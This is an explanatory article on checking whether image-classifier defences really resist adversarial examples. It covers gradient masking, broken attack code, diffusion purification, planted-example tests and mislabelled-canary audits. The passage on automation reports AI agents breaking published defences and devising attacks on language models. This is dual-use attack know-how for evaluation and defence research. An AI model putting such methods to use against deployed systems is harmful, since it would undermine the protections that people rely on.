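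Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then took 100 steps, estimating the overall slope of the loss at each one from 20,000 random changes to the image, with a typical size of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version and from 13.1% to 0% for the version with ordinary training.

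This attack needs about two million evaluations per image, so the defence did increase the computation an attack requires. Athalye and colleagues argue that this increase should not count as robustness. They consider two models equally robust if both have the same adversarial examples, even if finding one takes a second on the first model and ten seconds on the second.

### Losses that reward the wrong thing

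A loss can be unsuitable for an attack because it is hard to increase. One of the thirteen defences trains a network to output a point, and assigns the image to the class whose centre is closest to that point. Its developers attacked it with cross-entropy, using the negative squared distances as class scores. The highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200, and gaps that large make the gradient of cross-entropy almost zero. Dividing the scores by a constant to shrink the gaps lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised the distance to each wrong centre in turn instead, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

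With some losses, the network may still classify an image correctly even when the attack reaches the highest possible value. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found an inconsistent one in the evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence with a separate detector for each class. In one version of the defence, the image is assigned to the class whose detector gives the highest score. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes but ignored the correct class's score, which could still be higher.

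Suppose the detectors give a photograph of a dog 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and the attacker can choose between two alterations:

| | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Answer | Developers' loss | "Cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration A | 10 | 8 | dog | 8 | −2 |
| Alteration B | 4 | 6 | cat | 6 | +2 |

Only B fools the classifier, but A has the higher loss. A perfect optimiser would therefore return A, and the evaluator would record a failed attack. More steps or restarts would only make the attack more likely to return A. An attack can avoid this problem by maximising a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, which is positive only when the classifier is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues used such a difference, targeting each wrong class in turn, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37% at a budget of 8/255.

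With more than two classes, cross-entropy is not strictly consistent either. If an alteration leaves the right class with a probability of 30% and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, the loss is 1.20 and the answer is still right. If another alteration leaves the right class with 45% and gives one wrong class 55%, the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the answer is wrong.

An attack can succeed even when its loss is inconsistent. Another of the thirteen defences takes a majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, knowing that this loss was inconsistent, and still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. But if the attack had failed, the failure would not have shown that the defence was robust, even if the search had been perfect.

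### Missing parts, short searches and faulty code

Some attacks fail because they leave out part of the defence. Mixup inference blends the input with other randomly chosen images, classifies the blends and averages the results. Its developers tested it with an adaptive attack that generated several adversarial examples without accounting for the blending, then averaged them. The defence kept about 57% accuracy against this attack. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient calculation, which reduced the accuracy to 43.9%.

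An attack can also fail because it doesn't account for a detector. One defence adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change in an unusual way. It detects images made by PGD, which tends to make the network more confident than it is on ordinary photographs. It also detects images from attacks that look for the smallest change, because these images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the network's answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an unaltered photograph from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their adversarial examples.

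Other evaluations simply stop too soon. The developers of one defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with each other, ran PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Such an attack reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as Tramèr and colleagues extended the search:

| Attack (budget 0.01) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
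| Original | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three restarts | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Code can also mask gradients by accident. One defence combined many two-way classifiers. It put their scores through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then took logarithms. The sigmoid turns a score of 20 into 0.999999998, which the usual 32-bit precision rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient disappears. The developers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure should have been a warning, because no classifier can withstand changes of half the colour range. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and ran a thorough targeted attack, which reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

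In another case, the developers' version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. On images that the network classifies confidently, the gradient of cross-entropy is often below 10⁻⁵, so the attack hardly changes the image. The developers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign intentionally, but this poor choice affects the score in the same way as an accidental omission would.

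### Diffusion-based purification

A newer family of defences combines long computations with randomness. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the input image to mask the attacker's changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

Computing the exact gradient of diffusion purification takes a great deal of memory, which is partly why *ADBM* (2024) considers earlier evaluations insufficient. BPDA, which approximates the gradient by treating the purifier as if it changed nothing, also works poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how much different purifiers change unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so the approximation is reasonable for these steps, but diffusion purifiers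 change them too much for it to be accurate.

An attack can save memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when it needs the gradient. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier programs that did this. Some used too few random samples. Others, because of a rounding problem, computed the gradient for slightly different time steps from those the defence had used. When Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients but kept the old scoring method, the robust accuracy of DiffPure, one of the original defences of this kind, fell from 62.11% to 48.05% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their attack took 10 steps, compared with up to 100 for earlier ones.

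Kassis and colleagues also objected to the scoring in most earlier evaluations, which purified the finished adversarial example once and checked the classifier's answer. If an altered image fools the classifier after 10% of purifications, the classifier will usually label it correctly in a single test, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% when they counted an image as broken if any of ten purifications led to an error, and 39.45% when the defence took a majority vote over ten purifications.

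The 17.19% applies only where attackers can resubmit an image, and it would fall further if they had more tries. The majority vote is fairer to the defence. It puts DiffPure at roughly the level of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, which keeps 44% under AutoAttack. (Kassis and colleagues used only 256 test images, so a gap of five points could be chance.)

Robust accuracy fell much further for MimicDiffusion, a more recent purifier, from 92.67% in the original evaluation to 25.78% when Kassis and colleagues measured it under a majority vote. MimicDiffusion builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attack has to calculate the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow.

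Researchers disagree about how to attack random defences. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging the gradient over all the random draws can mislead an attack, and they concentrate on the purifications that are easiest to exploit. Kassis and colleagues repeated this attack with corrected gradients and consider it no better than plain averaging. Their majority-vote results support this view. DiffPure's accuracy was 38.28% under DiffHammer and 39.45% under plain averaging, a difference of three images, and on another purifier plain averaging did better, reducing accuracy to 16.8% compared with DiffHammer's 25.39%. But when one error in ten purifications was enough for the attack to succeed, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for plain averaging. Kassis and colleagues attribute this gap to random variation, which is possible, but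 18 images out of 256 is a large difference. An attacker who needs only one success may do better with Wang and colleagues' approach.

Randomness seems to provide much of the protection in diffusion-based purification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) studies attacks that know the random draws in advance and concludes that these defences evade attacks through randomness and do not really remove the attacker's changes.

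Kassis and colleagues used an attack that makes smooth changes over large areas of an image to reduce the accuracy of purifiers to between 0% and about 3%, even under a majority vote. This attack limits how different the image looks rather than how far each colour value moves, so it tests a different threat model. *TARO* (2026) proposes a new purifier and reports that it withstands this attack much better than older purifiers, which score 0.0%. Given the history of such claims, TARO's result needs confirmation from an attack designed for that purifier.

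### Why adversarial training has held up better

Plain adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or denoising to the network, so PGD can use the true gradient of the whole model. The two defences from 2018 that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, measured 47% accuracy under attack and could not refute its claims.

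Many developers combine a new defence with adversarial training and report that the two together are stronger. The table compares four such combinations with adversarial training alone, on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. One of these defences, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image.

| Added to adversarial training | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Adversarial training alone |
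|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

Three of the four additions made the network less robust, and the fourth made almost no difference. Athalye et al. (for thermometer encoding) and Tramèr et al. (for ME-Net) give the same explanation, which is that the network never learns to resist strong attacks if the added component weakens the attack used in training.

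Adversarial training can also mask gradients without any added component. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues studied TRADES, a popular variant that penalises the network when its outputs on an original image and an altered copy differ. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. One scored 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. A developer who chose the network with the higher PGD score would have picked the one that was about half as robust under AutoAttack.

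Li and colleagues count a run as masked if accuracy is at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Seven of ten runs were masked at their default settings, all ten when the penalty had a third of its default weight, and none when it had twice the default. On CIFAR-10, only one run in 18 was masked. They believe that the network overfits to the training attack and ends up where its gradients are little use to an attacker. They fix this by adding random noise to a few batches of training images whenever a warning measure rises, which brought the scores back to about 24.5% under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack exposed the problem without adaptation, so the results cast doubt mainly on TRADES networks that developers tested only with PGD.

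### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they attacked, and on two of these it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. They also argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed program, but it does not rule out a program that reads a new defence's code and writes an attack for it, which AI agents can now attempt.

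Carlini and Tramèr later helped to build a test of this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within the usual budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The agent works in four stages: it gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends this to a full attack.

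In the first version of the study, the best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run, made 22 differentiable, found a useful single attack step for 13 and broke 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a differentiable version to attack. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version does not have. Other failures were in attack design. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that gave no useful direction, the agent never found the right fix.

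The scores rose within months. In the final version, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while several agents together broke 37% and 87%. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now. A score of 100% may be impossible, because some of the defences could be truly robust. For instance, the best known attacks leave the network of Mądry and colleagues with slightly more than half of its clean accuracy, so they would not count as breaking it.

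Agents can also improve the search itself. The blog post *AI Agent Research* describes a March 2026 study in which Claude Code devised attacks on language models that outperformed 33 published methods. For image classifiers, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that simple algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break defences far better than a person could. Human skill was needed to give the algorithm a usable gradient and a suitable loss, and by 2025 agents could do this for more than a third of the published defences. When an agent fails on a new defence, an evaluator should first check how far it got, since an agent that never got the code to run has not tested the defence.

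## Testing an attack before trusting its failure

An attack that broke many earlier networks may still work badly on a new one. As Carlini and colleagues point out, researchers have tuned the existing attacks and their default settings only against existing defences. An evaluator therefore needs to test the attack on the defence being evaluated. Passive checks examine the attack's results for signs that it is working badly, while an active test plants adversarial examples in the network and counts how many the attack finds.

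### Warning signs in the results

Three passive checks take only a few extra runs:

1. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker can turn the picture into anything. If it does not, the search is failing.
2. Attacks that use the gradient should do better than attacks that do not. RobustBench flags an evaluation if Square Attack finds lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks.
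3. Adding steps should soon stop changing the score. If twice as many steps still lower the accuracy noticeably, the first run stopped too early, and the second may have done so too.

Measured accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks for reading ballots, found that APGD's results on one network did not change steadily with the budget. Two other networks returned gradients of exactly zero because, after training, they often gave one class a probability that rounded to exactly 1. A modified DLR loss solved the problem.

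Some developers check the gradient directly. They move the image a small distance η in a random direction v, and then the same distance the opposite way, and compare the losses:

measured slope = [ L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ] / 2η

One check for gradient masking moves the image a small distance η in some direction, measures the slope of the loss, and compares it with the slope that the gradient predicts. In *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a new defence, the two slopes usually differed by between 0.001 and 0.01, while the gradient had a typical length of 1.67. The paper concludes that the defence does not mask gradients. But η was at most 0.01, and an ordinary ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, so each value moved by only about 0.00003, about 150 times less than 1/255. The check therefore shows that the gradient is accurate very close to the image, but not that following it for many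 steps leads to an adversarial example.

### Six indicators of a failing attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such warning signs into six measurements that a program can make.

| Problem | How the program detects it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute for the troublesome step (BPDA) |
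| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that does not fool the network | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or longer steps |
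| Failed transfer | The altered image fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Failure without a limit | The attack finds no error even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on a few images before running the attack, because an attack with useless gradients would waste computation. The next three indicators use the record of the finished attack. If none of these gives a warning and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it without a limit on a few images.

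Pintor and colleagues discovered silent success, in which an attack fools the network but is recorded as a failure. They found that the versions of PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image they reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. As a result, the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only each layer's largest signals, wrongly counted 23% of the test images as robust.

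Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation set off at least one indicator. After they applied the remedies, the measured accuracies, which had ranged from 32% to 95%, fell to 9% or less. Two evaluations that they considered sound, of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, set off none. They had chosen most of the defences because other researchers had already shown that the evaluations were wrong, so this good result does not show how often the indicators would catch an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

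The same experiments show that neither cross-entropy nor DLR is always the better loss. On a network trained by defensive distillation, which makes the class probabilities extreme, accuracy under APGD was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. On a defence that detects and rejects adversarial examples, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

An attack with no limit on perturbation size can also fail when the evaluation is sound. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a limit on six published robust models, using ten images for each. Five of the models were adversarially trained, and on each of these the attack failed on two to five images. They conclude that the evaluations of all six models are unreliable, which seems too strong for these five. An unlimited search can get stuck far outside the budget of 8/255, so its failure is weak evidence about how well the attack searches within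 that budget. Later attacks have also hardly lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks. The sixth model's evaluation is more suspect, because the unlimited attack failed on all ten images and the model's measured accuracy of 90% at 8/255 is far above the best figure on RobustBench.

Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may still lower the score even if no indicator gives a warning. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none. For example, an attack may climb smoothly to a low peak of the loss inside the budget and stop there, with its gradient available, its loss stable and its search finished. Testing the attack with an unlimited budget may not reveal the problem either, because it may then have enough room to get past the peak and succeed.

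### A gradient-free attack exposes masking

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) provided a clear case of masking. It compared neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to each training image. It also tested random feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine by passing the image through thousands of randomly chosen wave functions.

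Their gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient by trial. It picks +1 or −1 at random for every pixel, which gives a pattern Δ, and compares the loss when it adds and subtracts a small multiple of this pattern:

estimated gradient = [ L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ) ] / 2α · Δ

It averages 16 or more of these estimates, then takes a step as PGD would. The table shows the results on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, for a kernel machine and a random feature classifier. Both use the Laplacian kernel, a measure of similarity.

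| Budget | Kernel machine, PGD | Kernel machine, SPSA | Random features, PGD | Random features, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.56% | 91.82% | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 85.08% | 88.00% | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 62.61% | 76.55% | 81.08% | 8.55% |

Judged by PGD alone, the two classifiers would have seemed about equally robust at 8/255, and the approximation much more robust than the original at 20/255. But SPSA reduced the random feature classifier to below-chance accuracy at 20/255. Its PGD results were suspicious anyway, because it still had 59.37% accuracy at 55/255, more than a fifth of the full brightness range.

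Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to how the Laplacian kernel sets the frequencies of the random waves. Most are moderate, but a few are extremely high. For example, a high-frequency wave could change the loss by only 0.0001 and still have a slope of 10, enough to mask an overall slope of 1 in the gradient that PGD follows. As with k-Winners-Take-All, comparing the loss at points further apart gives a more reliable slope.

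SPSA was weaker than PGD on all the other models in this comparison, which Yadav and colleagues take to confirm that those models do not mask gradients. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because SPSA was often a poor attack and could have missed a good deal of masking. On another kernel machine, a support vector machine with the same kernel, PGD left 26.91% accuracy at 32/255 and SPSA left 76.26%. If masking had raised the accuracy under PGD to 70%, PGD would still have seemed the stronger attack. All of their attacks on images also used cross-entropy, so comparing them cannot reveal a fault in the loss.

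### Planting adversarial examples

None of these checks shows how many adversarial examples an attack misses, because nobody knows how many exist. Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the network so that an adversarial example must exist. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

1. Make 999 random variations of the image, all slightly inside the budget.
2. Make one more variation at the edge of the budget, with every colour value raised or lowered by the full ε. This will be the planted example.
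3. Run the image and all the variations through the network up to its last layer before the class scores, and record the features.
4. Train a new final layer that puts the image and the 999 inner variations in class 0 and the planted example in class 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
5. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original network's, since some attacks fail only because the scores are very large or very small.
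6. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the image.

The result is a two-class network with the same features as the defence. The new classes mean nothing to a person, but the attack must still find an allowed change that alters the network's answer. Such a change certainly exists, so an attack that fails was too weak to find it. Zimmermann and colleagues repeat this for 512 CIFAR-10 images, and an attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them.

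Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences with better attacks. The test's warning about the other two led Zimmermann's team to break them as well.

One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, who had reported 60.15% robust accuracy. Their attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified networks because of a mistake in the evaluation code. The network contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages that should stay fixed after training. The code let these averages change, so the network behaved differently while the attack was running. Zimmermann and colleagues held the averages constant and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The corrected attack succeeded in every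 modified network and reduced the robust accuracy of the unmodified defence to at most 1%.

The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, uses a detector to reject adversarial examples. An attack on such a defence has to fool the classifier with an input that the detector accepts, so the planted example must be one that the detector accepts. But the detector may accept nearly everything in the modified task, in which case an attack that ignores the detector could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests. The original attack ignored it, and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that imitated the features of an unaltered image scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

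### Flawed evaluations that passed

Two of the thirteen evaluations passed the test although they were wrong. One of them, of a defence called EMPIR that combines several networks, used a sound attack but had it move each image away from the class the network predicted instead of the true class. If the network had already misclassified a picture of a dog as a cat, the attack moved it away from "cat" and sometimes corrected the mistake. The evaluation then counted the image as robust. The planted test could not reveal this error because the modified network classifies every starting image correctly, so the predicted and true classes are always the same.

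In the other case, the defence was feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, and the test was too easy. Random changes alone found an adversarial example in more than 75% of the modified networks, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the number of inner variations to 9,999. An attack could therefore pass the test without searching well.

The test could miss other mistakes for similar reasons. The modified network has only one incorrect class, so the test cannot detect when an attack concentrates on a poorly chosen incorrect class, which was a common weakness of untargeted attacks on real networks. The modified network also replaces the original final layer, so it may not reproduce a fault in that layer. Defences that classify in some other way, for example by comparing an image with its nearest neighbours, need their own version of the test.

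### How difficult the test should be

An evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner variations, because the new layer then has to give the right answer at more points around the image. Adding planted examples makes it easier. The most direct way to change the difficulty is to move the threshold between the two classes. Suppose the planted example scores 1 and the closest inner variation scores 0. With a threshold of 0.5, many other changes near the edge of the budget would also count as adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold 99.9% of the way to the planted example's score, so very few other changes cross it.

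The success rate of a random attack, which tries 200 points inside the budget and 200 at its corners, measures the test's difficulty. On the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, moving the threshold closer to the planted example lowered the success rates of the random attack, the original PGD attack and AutoPGD, while the minimum-norm attack FAB still succeeded every time. FAB was also stronger than PGD and AutoPGD on the real defence, so a hard enough test ranked the attacks correctly.

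A test can also be so hard that a good attack fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting, making the test easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, and then comparing its success rate with that of the random attack. If the two rates are close, the attack's success shows very little. Because the evaluator can adjust the test until the attack passes, a report should always include the random attack's success rate. Zimmermann and colleagues do not say exactly how large the gap between the two rates has to be.

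An attack can fail the test and still be useful. For four of the defences, the improved attacks that broke them scored below 95% on the test. These attacks had greatly lowered the measured accuracy, but even better ones may exist.

### How much a failed attack should count

The share of planted examples that an attack finds can be used to estimate what its failures are worth. Let p be the probability, before the attack, that an adversarial example exists for a given image, and let d be the probability that the attack finds one if it exists. The attack can fail because an example exists and it missed it, which has a probability of p(1 − d), or because none exists, which has a probability of 1 − p. Bayes' rule then gives

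P(an example exists, given that the attack failed) = p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p) ].

For an image protected by a new defence of a kind that has usually been broken, p = 0.9 is a reasonable starting point. If the attack finds 4% of existing examples, as the original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence did with planted ones, the probability after a failed attack is 0.864/0.964, or about 0.90, which is almost unchanged. The table gives the results for better attacks and for a more optimistic starting point.

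| Share of existing examples that the attack finds | Remaining probability if p = 0.9 | Remaining probability if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If p is 0.9 and an attack that only just passes the planted test, at 95%, finds nothing, there is still almost a one in three chance that an adversarial example exists. Raising the pass rate to 99% makes that chance much smaller, because the attack then misses 1% of examples instead of 5%.

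Running a second attack that also finds 95% would lower the probability from 0.31 to 0.02, but only if the two attacks miss examples independently. If they always miss the same ones, the probability stays at 0.31.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows p for a new defence, and d has to be the share of real adversarial examples that the attack finds, which may be higher or lower than the share of planted ones it finds. A planted example is a random corner of the budget that the new layer has to single out, whereas a real one usually exploits something the network learned during training.

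Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *SoundnessBench* how hard planted adversarial examples can be to find. They wanted to test verifiers, programs that try to prove a network robust, and needed adversarial examples that ordinary attacks would miss. They trained networks to misclassify chosen inputs and used adversarial training to make the networks resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They also limited how far the wrong class's score could exceed the right one's at each chosen input, because a large difference made the input easier for attacks to find. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every example it found, which left 206 hidden examples in 26 networks.

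The attack used for this last step finds none of the 206, by construction, but it might find 95% or more of the examples in a test like Zimmermann's. A detection rate therefore depends on how the examples were planted as well as on the attack. Zhou and colleagues built an extreme case, and ordinary training may rarely produce examples so well hidden. Still, their networks show that an attack can fail on every image even when each has an adversarial example. Their method exposed errors in several leading verifiers, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used a set of such networks to catch false proofs.

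### Deliberately mislabelled training images

In November 2026, Jung and Szyller published an audit that plants something different, namely training images with wrong labels, which they call canaries. They first train a reference network and look for images that a small change is likely to push into another class. For each training image, let m be the score of the true class minus the score of the runner-up. They then calculate

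s = m − ε · (sum of the absolute slopes of m),

which estimates the smallest difference an attacker can reach within the budget. If m is 2 and the slopes add up to 100, a budget of 8/255 gives a value of about −1.1, so an attack should be able to change the answer.

In the main experiment, Jung and Szyller took the 500 CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest values, 1% of the training set, and relabelled each one as its runner-up class. They then trained a new network on the whole set using Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method. The network learned the wrong label for 67.4% of these canaries. On those it had mislearned, they ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 to change its prediction to the true class. This worked for 91.10% of them, and a budget of 4/255 was enough for 61.13%. An ordinary attack on correctly classified test images succeeded on only 36.82%.

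The two percentages are not comparable, although Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit exposes failures that standard evaluation largely misses. In the audit, the network starts with a wrong answer and the attacker makes it right, which is the reverse of an ordinary attack. A canary that shows a dog still looks like a dog, so most of what the network has learned about dogs helps the attack. A successful recovery is also not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the network ends up classifying the picture correctly.

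The audit's control experiment supports this objection. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an ordinary training image from the same class with a similar value of s, and kept its label unchanged. The network gave the runner-up class for 119 of these 500 images. PGD changed the prediction to the true class for 118 of the 119 (99.16%), with a smaller average perturbation than for the canaries (2.82/255 compared with 3.87/255). The high recovery rate therefore also occurs when the network makes an ordinary mistake on an image of this kind, so it does not depend on planting wrong labels.

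Choosing images near the decision boundary is not the main reason for the high rate either. When Jung and Szyller chose the canaries at random and relabelled them with the runner-up class, the network learned only 13.4% of the wrong labels, but PGD reversed 85.07% of those. When the labels were random too, the network learned 3% and PGD reversed only 12 of those 15 images (80%). The rate covers only canaries to which the network gives the wrong label, though, and these may be unusually ambiguous images even in a random selection.

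The recovery rate also depends on how firmly the network has learned the wrong label. In a separate experiment, Jung and Szyller included the canaries up to ten times in the training data. The share of wrong labels that the network learned rose from 25% with one copy to 60.2% with ten, while the recovery rate fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. This dependence makes defences hard to compare. The recovery rate under TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was only 64.29%, but that may reflect firmer learning rather than greater robustness, because the network had learned 98% of the wrong labels.

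The audit shows that an average hides large differences between images, and that some images need only a very small change to alter the answer. It cannot replace the planted-example test, because there may be no change within the budget that restores the true class. If PGD fails on a canary, the evaluator cannot tell whether the search was too weak or no such change exists.

The audit can give a more definite result for defences with certificates, because a single change of answer inside a certified region would disprove the certificate. Jung and Szyller tested two such defences, randomised smoothing and CROWN-IBP, and found no such change. But the certificates covered much smaller changes to canaries than to regular images. With randomised smoothing, the certified changes had an average Euclidean length of 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for regular images. With CROWN-IBP, which limits the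 change to each colour value separately, the averages were about 2/255 and 12/255, and about 4.6% of the canaries had no certified region at all. These certificates apply to whatever answer the network gives, so for a canary they guarantee that the wrong answer will not change.

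## Which kinds of change an evaluation covers

Even a perfect search covers only the changes the evaluator allows. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per colour value may still fail when someone rotates the picture, puts a patch on it or changes a few pixels a lot. But if the evaluator allows changes large enough to turn the picture into something else, the evaluation may count a reasonable answer as an error.

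### Robust to one kind of change, fragile under another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) use a simple two-class task to show that whether a feature is robust depends on which changes are allowed. Each input has one strong value, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak, noisy ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each averaging 0.03 times the label, as in the earlier example of noisy signals.

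If an attacker may move every value by 0.06, it can change the sign of the weak values' average but hardly move the strong value, so a classifier should rely on the strong value. If the attacker may instead change the values by a total of 2, it can move the strong value from +1 to −1. A classifier should then rely on the weak values, which add up to about 300 in size and would barely be affected by a change of 2.

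No classifier can resist both attacks. After the first attack, an input of class +1 has a strong value that usually points to +1 and weak values that point to −1. An input of class −1 looks the same after the second attack, which flips its strong value and leaves its weak values pointing to −1. The classifier must treat the two inputs alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Tramèr and Boneh prove that average accuracy under the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which is what guessing would give. They prove nearly the same limit when one attack makes small changes to every value and the other is a rotation, which can hide the strong value among the weak ones.

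Real networks show a similar conflict. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under such changes. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between such a change and one that altered the colour values by a total of up to 2000/255, enough to move about eight of the 3,072 values across their full range. It was 8.7% when the alternative was to rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

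Training on both small pixel changes and rotations raised that last figure to 65.7%. But an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change reduced it to 56.0%, so testing each kind of change separately can also overstate robustness.

An attack's search can also fail when it is run on a new kind of change. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel learned to ignore brightness below a threshold. Large changes to a few pixels can cross that threshold, but most pixels in these pictures are black, so the threshold masks the gradient that an attack would use to find such changes. The network seemed robust to them until Tramèr and Boneh ran attacks that need no gradients.

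### Attacks that the training did not include

Developers cannot train against every kind of change, so some researchers test networks on attacks left out of training, which they call unforeseen attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built six such attacks for ImageNet photographs, including artificial fog and snow, JPEG compression, and elastic distortions that bend the picture. The attacker adjusts each effect to mislead the network, for example by choosing the direction and intensity of the snowflakes.

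The score is a network's total accuracy across six strengths of an attack, as a percentage of the total that networks trained against that attack can reach. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as those networks. The table shows networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes to resist changes to each colour value.

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score on the same kind of change | Mean score on six unforeseen attacks |
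|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

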